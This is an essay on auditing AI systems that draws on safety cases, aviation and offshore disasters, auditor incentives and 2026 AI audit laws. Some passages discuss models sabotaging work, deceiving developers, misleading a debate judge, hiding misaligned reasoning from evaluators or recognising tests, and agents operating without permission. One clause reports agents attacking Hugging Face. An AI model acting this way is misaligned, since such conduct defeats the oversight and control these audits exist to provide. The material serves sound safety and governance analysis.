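Most AI products combine one company's model with data, tools and software from others, so someone needs to do the integrator's job of checking whether the parts are safe together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed the literature on such audits. Of the 4,259 documents screened, 58 examined how an AI system's parts fit together or how the system fits its surroundings.

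They sorted these audits by what joins to what, and their hospital examples show the differences:

| Connection | Example of a question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Parts of one AI system | Does the transfer of patients' records into a diagnostic model introduce errors? |
| An AI system and its surroundings | How do doctors use the system's advice when they decide whom to treat first? |
| Several AI systems | What happens when a commercial language model summarises records for a second model that predicts risk? |

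A test of any one model could miss all of these. Davis and colleagues compare them with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they attribute largely to integration failures. Boeing updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter the errors it could cause.

They judged the AI audits by three things aerospace expects of an audit: an independent outside auditor, an established standard, and tests of the whole system for system-level faults. The audits mostly failed the first two. About three-quarters used an internal approach, fewer than one in 20 referred to an established standard, and 38 of the 58 documents mainly proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Even the third was sometimes doubtful. For example, one study of systems for diagnosing skin cancer claimed to audit the system but measured only the model's accuracy.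 Only four of the documents dealt with robots.

Davis and colleagues searched the literature in November 2024, so their review doesn't cover later changes in practice. It also relied on academic databases, so it may have missed audits that companies did not publish. It is better evidence of the state of research than of how many audits take place.

Audits of several AI systems together were the weakest. Those involving general-purpose models usually examined either the developer's model or the customer's product, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. Customers may also have little control over the model they depend on. Belo, a financial start-up in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning and could appeal only through an online form. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts.

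In robotics, dividing the duties works partly because the maker can give the integrator facts that remain useful in the finished cell. If the maker states how long an arm takes to stop with a given load at a given speed, the integrator can put that time into the distance formula and check it by measuring on site. An AI developer can give its customers an error rate, but a rate measured on the developer's test questions may not hold for the customer's users, and the next update may make it outdated. For the division to work in AI, integrators would need results for stated conditions, notice before a model changes, and enough access to repeat the tests in their own product.

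## Safety cases

An inspector can check a light grid against a formula because a committee worked out what makes a light grid safe, but nobody has done that for most of what a frontier model does. Where no such rules exist, some regulators have instead asked the company to show in writing why its system is safe enough, in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the usual definition, which begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" and limits the claim to a given use in a given environment.

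Safety rules also rest on an argument, but auditors rarely see it. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an auditor can check every document a safety standard requires while the reason those documents show the product is safe stays implicit. This does little harm until one of the standard's assumptions stops being true, such as the assumption that safety functions are simple. A safety case requires the company to write down the reasoning for its own system, so that others can challenge it.

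### Piper Alpha

British nuclear operators have written safety cases since 1965. The offshore oil industry had to start after a fire killed 167 people.

On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental, removed a safety valve from one of two pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift apparently didn't know. When the other pump failed that evening, they started the one missing its valve, and gas leaked around the plate and exploded. The walls around the machinery could resist fire but not a blast. The fire pumps did not start automatically because staff had switched them to manual to protect divers in the water. Gas pipelines from other platforms then burst. Many of the victims waited in the living quarters for an evacuation that did not happen, and died of smoke inhalation.

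Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the fire, and Cullen judged such inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. He wanted each operator to work out what could kill people on its own platform. An operator can comply with a rule that requires a fire wall without checking whether an explosion would knock the wall down first.

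Regulations made this a legal requirement in 1992. The operator had to send the HSE a safety case for each installation and could not run the installation unless the HSE accepted the case. The case had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that the operator had made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

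### Automated vehicles and UL 4600

Automated vehicles had a similar shortage of rules. In April 2020 UL, which began as a fire insurers' laboratory, published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case and gives long lists of hazards and other topics that the case must address or justify leaving out, from dirty sensors to people who behave unexpectedly near the road. An assessor independent of the project then reviews the case. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test. American law doesn't require companies to follow the standard, so it binds only those that choose it or whose partners insist on it.

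Adler and Klaes explain that a list of approved methods would work badly for a vehicle that relies on machine learning. The functional safety standards don't specify how effective their recommended software methods have to be, so nobody can check whether a new method for neural networks is equally good. They also report that image classifiers typically misclassify between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases, while the strictest safety level allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. They would instead let the maker choose its own measures and argue that the combination is enough.

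One example is an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. The safety case has to state the assumption that clothing won't hide the heat. Once the assumption is written down, the factory can restrict what people wear near the machine.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. A reasoning step links each claim to its sub-claims. If the sub-claims are true and the stated assumptions hold, then the claim is true. Engineers often draw this as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, the best-known format, claims go in rectangles, reasoning steps in parallelograms and evidence in circles. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

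Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix its billing software and most fears that the agent will accidentally delete customers' records.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent destroys customer records in fewer than 1 in 10,000 repairs |
| Sub-claim 1 | It tries to delete records it should keep in fewer than 1 in 1,000 repairs |
| Evidence for 1 | 3,000 trial repairs on a copy of the software, without one such attempt |
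| Sub-claim 2 | A filter that screens the agent's commands misses fewer than 1.5% of these attempts |
| Evidence for 2 | 200 harmful commands that engineers planted, all of which the filter blocked |

Records are lost only if the agent tries to delete them and the filter misses the attempt, so the argument multiplies the two rates:

0.001 × 0.015 = 0.000015,

or about one repair in 67,000. Each sub-claim has 95% confidence behind it, so both are true with at least 90% confidence. On paper the company has beaten its target with room to spare.

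A reviewer notices that all 200 planted commands were plain instructions to delete something. The agent might instead move the records to a temporary folder that another program empties every night. Nobody tested whether the filter would recognise this. If the filter misses every such attempt, the evidence supports only the first figure, 1 in 1,000, which is ten times what the top claim allows.

Safety engineers call an objection like this a defeater. It means the evidence no longer establishes sub-claim 2, though it doesn't show that the agent will ever delete anything. The company could repeat the test with indirect deletions, but it would do better to remove the agent's permission to change the live records, because then the argument wouldn't depend on someone having thought of every way the agent could delete them.

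### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the loss, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, was meant to find dangers of this kind.

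The *Nimrod Review* found that most people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as finished. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the crash.

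*CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on finding flaws in such arguments, gives the Nimrod as its example of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for a belief and overlook evidence against it. Confirmation bias was Leveson's main objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that an engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and can usually find some. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, since most papers in favour of them were by advocates and described how to write a safety case.

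Reviewers don't always catch a bad argument. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) says they may have to do "industrial archaeology" to find out what a safety case is claiming, and may end up criticising its presentation instead of its argument. They usually know much less about the system than its developers, who write as if readers shared their knowledge.

### Writing down the objections

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept these criticisms and propose to make self-criticism part of the document. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks developers to search systematically for defeaters and record each one with its answer, much as engineers log hazards. It also suggests writing a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. Good external reviewers help too, but they tend to arrive after the developers have made most of their decisions.

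An outside review can add little assurance, as the Nimrod case shows. The Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed BAE Systems' work without properly reading the reports. Recorded objections can also give false assurance. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, weak objections that make a case look well tested because its authors can easily answer them. It proposes that authors state why they raised or dismissed each doubt and what they assumed in doing so. This gives a reviewer something to check, but a team that doesn't want to find a fatal objection can still fill in every card.

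Researchers have studied the arguments in safety cases much more than the accidents. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues compiled a taxonomy of the fallacies they found in real safety arguments. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, of NASA, later reviewed methods for calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. The methods' inventors had mostly offered an example in which the result looked reasonable, and Graydon and Holloway found other examples in which it didn't.

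These studies show that real safety cases contain mistakes and that nobody has a reliable way to score the cases. They don't show whether safety cases reduce accidents. Evidence from the British offshore industry alone can't settle this, because other things changed at about the same time as safety cases were introduced. Responsibility for inspecting platforms moved from the energy department to the HSE, and every operator had just seen the Piper Alpha fire.

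I don't read this as a reason to give up on safety cases, since almost no audit mechanism has been tested in that way.

### The first proposals for AI

Two papers applied the idea to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety Cases*, published in March by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, sorts the arguments into four kinds. The easiest to make is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once a system is capable of causing one, the developer can argue that monitors and other controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy and wouldn't try. If people can no longer check the system's work, the developer can, as a last resort, defer to the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility.

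*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., October 2024) explains how developers could use safety cases in their own decisions and how governments could require them. It also discusses what would still have to happen before decisions could rely heavily on them.

The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since written "sketches" and templates, which set out an argument before all the evidence exists. One covers a model that is too weak to help with serious cyberattacks, and another covers an agent controlled by monitoring. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addresses the harder claim that a system is honest. During training, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a human judges the debate. The argument for honesty rests on four assumptions: the system has become good at debating, good debaters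 are mostly honest, the system stays honest once in use, and the setting can tolerate a few errors. The second assumption is the most doubtful, because a clever debater might win by misleading the judge. Researchers can use the sketch to see which gap to work on.

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, think that this literature uses the name "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. Most of the AI proposals justify a decision to deploy, so they rely on tests of a finished model. In aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues also criticize one of the institute's templates for attaching evidence directly to a claim, without the reasoning that should connect them.

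Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazardous events, a model deceiving its developers and a model helping somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, and look for controls on each during development, deployment and later use. This is closer to what an offshore operator has to do. But this example is also only an illustration, and they acknowledge that there are no established AI standards a developer could use to derive detailed safety requirements.

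Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply seems fair when engineers begin the safety case on the first day of development, but it hardly answers the objection when a company writes one the month before a launch.

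### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic called the document a risk report because it did not claim to have met a risk level set in advance. Haddon-Cave had wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" for a related reason, to discourage people from assuming that a system is safe. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea.

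METR read the unredacted version and agreed that the risk was low. But METR (2025) thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. This only slightly lowered METR's confidence, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

Later reviews were less favourable. Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a separate argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. It concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument, and an updated review reached the same conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so its conclusion doesn't mean the risk was high.

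In all these reviews, METR responded to a case that Anthropic had written, so Anthropic chose the claims and the order of the argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead itself assessed the risk that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without permission. An assessor who builds the argument is less likely to inherit the developer's blind spots, but needs more information.

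### OpenAI's training runs

On 28 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that such a case could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

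OpenAI's guidelines describe much of what the documentation should contain. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review training data, track whether models recognise tests, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers should review the safety case, each with the power to veto the training run. Their performance reviews should also take the safety case into account.

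These vetoes resemble the HSE's power to reject a platform's safety case, except that only company employees hold them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines as far ahead of current practice but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried in particular about relying on a list of known risks.

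By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Transluce, an outside assessor, will have access to safety case documentation about alignment tests, but thezvi points out that none of the four embedded assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

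### When experts disagree about the evidence

If an oil company claims that a wall can resist fire for an hour, it can test a sample in a furnace, and the regulator will accept the result. Engineers disagree about some evidence, as in the long dispute over software methods in IEC 61508, but for most physical hazards they agree well enough to recognise a bad argument.

AI researchers have no such agreement about the claims that matter most. They don't know how far a model's written reasoning reveals what it will do, or how well good behaviour in a test predicts behaviour elsewhere. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches before he resigned, argues that current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave safely after release, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A safety case for AI could therefore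 be well structured but rest on evidence that many researchers would reject.

Supporters can answer that a safety case at least exposes the disagreement, because it contains claims that reviewers can dispute, unlike a page of benchmark scores. In its first review, for example, METR traced the dispute to one question, whether the model could reason badly without its evaluators noticing, and estimated how much the answer mattered.

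This seems right, but METR could accept the gap because Opus 4 was not very capable. The same gap in the case for a much stronger model might undermine the conclusion. Someone then has to decide what happens while the experts disagree. An offshore operator has to persuade the HSE, and its platform can't operate without an accepted case. If a regulator applied that rule to frontier AI today, it might have to refuse the most capable models until the science improved. Developers would call that a ban, and some of their critics would say that blocking those models was the purpose of requiring a case. Without such a rule, a company can publish its case and carry on even if reviewers reject the argument.

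## Who audits, who pays and who supervises the auditors

A regulator that can block a system until it accepts the safety case needs people who can judge that case. They may be civil servants or work for a private firm, and in American aviation many work for the manufacturer. Auditors depend on others for their income and information, and either kind of dependence can give them reasons to overlook a problem.

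| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State inspectors | The state | Taxpayers, or the industry through compulsory fees | Workplace and nuclear inspections |
| Licensed private auditors | Usually the auditee, from an approved list | Usually the auditee | European notified bodies |
| Private auditors without a licence | The auditee | The auditee | Most evaluations of frontier AI |
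| The manufacturer's own staff, acting for the regulator | The manufacturer, under the regulator's rules | The manufacturer | Aircraft certification |

Licensing mainly lets a public body revoke an auditor's licence for bad work. The auditee can still choose and pay its auditor.

### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

For decades the FAA has let private individuals do part of its certification work, because it has never had enough engineers to check every detail of every aircraft. In 2019 Dan Elwell, its acting head, told Congress that doing without these individuals would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion.

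Under an older system, the FAA appointed engineers at each manufacturer to judge designs as the FAA would, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. In 2009 Boeing moved to a system called Organization Designation Authorization, in which the engineers had the same job but Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers. Boeing had about 1,500 of these engineers, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

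For each part of a new design, Boeing submits a plan for showing that the part complies with the rules. The FAA decides which plans to handle itself and which to delegate. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail about four times as far, and a false reading from one sensor was now enough to switch it on.

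The House transportation committee investigated what Boeing had told the FAA, and published the results in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020):

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to react when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a reaction within four seconds. Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA.
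- In 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the engineers acting for the FAA agreed. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if pilots needed simulator sessions.
- In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that the software now worked at low speeds.

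In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud. According to the inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the extension, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for training said they didn't.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the engineers who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The results suggest that pressure was common, but the survey wasn't specifically about the MAX, so they don't show who kept quiet about MCAS.

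Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each engineer the manufacturer selects, and assigns its own specialists to advise them. It can't delegate a finding on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about software that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. Supervisors who interfere with the engineers can be fined. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against the engineers but not eliminated them, because managers could still affect their pay and layoff ranking.

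The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation in 2025 for three years. It had separately taken back the issuing of airworthiness certificates for each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

Government engineers might not have caught the problem, because the simulator result was in Boeing's files and someone at Boeing would have had to tell them about it. But delegation gave the FAA less reason to ask, and the people who could have volunteered the result worked for the company that would lose money if they did.

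Regulators could be tempted to delegate AI audits to developers too, because a developer's researchers know its models better than any outsider does. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA, with the power to block or reverse a release. He wanted a qualified third party to do the testing, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill. That would copy the FAA's veto without its delegation, but an agency with few engineers might soon feel pressure to delegate as well, which is how the FAA came to rely on Boeing.

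### The implants that passed eight inspections

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 without noticing the substitution. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, and its staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand.

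French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported a high number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women in 65 countries had received PIP implants.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

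The EU has since tightened the rules. A notified body for medical devices must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, and nobody may be lead auditor for the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Teams that include foreign experts help assess the notified bodies.

PIP's deception was crude, and business records are an obvious thing for an AI auditor to check too. A developer that declares three large training runs but has paid for enough computing power for five should have to explain the difference. An auditor could make this check with the records of computing use that Brundage and colleagues include in their second assurance level. These records are most useful when some come from the cloud provider, because a developer can edit its own.

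### An experiment with pollution auditors

Two cases can show how an audit fails, but not how often audits fail or whether another arrangement would work better. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

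Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years:

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The plant chooses an auditor | The researchers assign one at random |
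| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated fee | A central pool pays a fixed fee |
| Checks | Rarely any | Engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements |
| Bonus | None | In the second year, more pay for more accurate reports |

The researchers also repeated measurements at plants in the ordinary system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

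Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and they reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

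This is unusually good evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the separate effect of each change is unknown. A government that copied only the central pool might not get the same results.

AI auditors would also be harder to check in this way. An engineer who suspects a false pollution reading can take another from the same chimney. A second team could repeat a benchmark on a stored copy of an AI model, but much of an AI audit consists of judgements, such as whether the safeguards are adequate. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. If honest teams often disagree, the regulator can't treat disagreement as a sign of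 dishonesty, or pay a bonus for accuracy.

### Workplace inspections chosen at random

State inspectors are not paid by the companies they inspect, but they could still be too few or too lenient to make a difference. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson examined this in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). California's workplace safety agency picked some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection, so the researchers could compare 409 inspected employers with 409 similar, eligible employers that it had not picked.

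Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected employers lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. They estimated that each inspection saved up to $355,000 in injury claims and pay for lost work over five years.

Random selection matters because agencies usually inspect after accidents. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so comparing injuries before and after inspections would overstate how much inspections reduce them.

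Levine and his co-authors compared state inspection with no inspection, not with private audits. The inspectors also dealt with hazards that people already understood, such as machines without guards, and the violations they found led to fines. The result shows that brief visits by outsiders with legal powers can prevent harm without ruining the companies. An agency that made equally brief visits to a frontier developer could not expect the same effect unless its inspectors knew what to look for.

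### An auditor of auditors

Supervision of private auditors is most developed in accounting, mainly because of the Enron scandal. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services and feared losing a very profitable client. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects samples of the firms' work and can fine or ban them. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors. They also fund the board through a compulsory fee, but have no say in which audit firms it inspects.

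*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommends a similar board for AI. The paper compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health, transport and the environment, and reviews research on what makes audits work. It concludes that an external audit could be little different from an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and doesn't have to do much about the findings.

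Some of the research that Raji and colleagues cite supports Gujarat's approach. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to avoid strict testers. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues therefore want a regulator or accreditation body to choose AI auditors, or a central fund to pay them. The board could also decide whether auditors must rotate, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

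Rotation has a drawback, because an auditor who knows a company well may notice more. The evidence on licensing is mixed. In several studies, stricter licensing did not improve accountants' work or dental patients' teeth. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional organisation, which would be less likely to create a shortage of auditors. They would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

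The evidence for training is stronger. In one study, food inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more consistent. AI auditors working with less settled rules could easily disagree more.

The PCAOB seems to have improved audits. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that auditors subject to its inspections did better work than those it could not inspect, and that some weak auditors left the market. Yet bad audits remain common. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board selects some audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong.

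A board that supervises auditors has to decide how much to publish. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix them, but investors may never learn that they existed. For AI, Raji and colleagues suggest a register of audit reports, with summaries that the public or approved applicants could read.

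*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on who writes the rules. It argues that fixed standards for AI can do harm because they multiply, conflict and go out of date. Within about a year, ChatGPT gained a new model, image input and a connection to an image generator. A standard written for the first version would have missed much of this. A permanent board could revise standards and retire old ones, with both developers and people whom AI might harm taking part.

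Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report a serious failure even if the developer fixes it during the audit. Otherwise the developer can submit an unsafe model, let the auditor find the problems, fix them and publish a clean result. If auditors must sign confidentiality agreements, they want the agreements to be public, so that readers know what the auditors aren't allowed to disclose.

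Their argument that AI needs a board rests mostly on comparison with other industries, and they acknowledge that medicines regulators have been vulnerable to capture. The case for revising the rules often is strong, but each revision also gives developers a chance to weaken them. Developers can afford to send experts to every meeting, which a patients' group probably can't.

### Nine industries and a staffing estimate

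In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine audit systems for a pattern that might show which audits a state should carry out itself. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms.

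Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries that had a few large companies and where audits were "critical". Audits were "critical" when the potential harm to outsiders was large, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies help to write the tests, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private laboratories do most of this work, and the government mainly checks the laboratories.

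Stein and colleagues turn this into a procedure with three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is very critical, the auditee shouldn't choose the auditor.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access, given how many audits are needed.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, they would have public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could check governance, most security arrangements and performance on standard benchmarks.

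The pattern describes what governments do, but Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether it works. AI's place in the pattern is also very uncertain. On their scale from 1 to 3, which averages all the industry and audit conditions, accounting scores 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on the assumptions. Someone who thinks AI is slightly riskier than accounting would therefore get a different answer from the procedure than someone who thinks it is riskier than a nuclear plant.

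They estimated how many staff a public body would need by dividing the number of auditing staff in other fields by the industry's revenue. They then applied the ratio to American generative AI, which they put at $25 billion in 2024:

| Field | Public auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 |
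| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |

The last row extrapolates from just 36 people and a market of about half a billion dollars, which shows how fragile the method is. Stein and colleagues call their estimates rough and note that demand for audits doesn't necessarily grow with revenue. For example, if AI revenue grew tenfold, the aviation ratio would imply a need for about 7,200 auditors, even if the same few companies released the same number of models.

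Their estimates for separate tasks are more useful. Reviewing a company's risk management might take one or two people up to four weeks. If the risks are critical, having experts attack one model could take 10 to 100 people one month. They give the same range for three other kinds of test, so all four would take roughly 40 to 400 person-months per model. Testing ten major models a year would require between 33 and 333 full-time people for these tests alone, which is at least consistent with their conclusion that a country like the United States might need hundreds of people.

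### What governments and companies have agreed to

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how to designate, suspend and remove "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer may pay its verifier at market rates but can't make the payment depend on the result. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

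SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. An audit that follows the state's standards counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but doesn't settle the case. This gives developers some reason to get an audit, an incentive Falco and colleagues had hoped courts would create.

An earlier version of the bill would have set up a seven-member commission, including the president of the state's accountancy board, to write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The legislature dropped the commission, so the enacted law has no permanent body like the one Manheim and colleagues want, although the agency must review its criteria regularly.

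The companion law, AB 1405, creates the register of AI auditors and sets standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The agency estimated that running a 2025 version of the register would have cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order N-9-26 covers his expert group on embedded evaluators.

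Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, went further in a draft they published in June 2026. Their draft would require every large frontier developer to retain a licensed verifier twice a year and show it unredacted documents. A federal centre would license the verifiers, discipline them and read their results, and could refer cases to the Attorney General. The FRONTIER Act also provides for licensed verifiers, but neither proposal has become law.

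In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These measures closely resemble what American law has required of listed companies since Enron. But the accord is voluntary and creates no body like the PCAOB to check the auditors.

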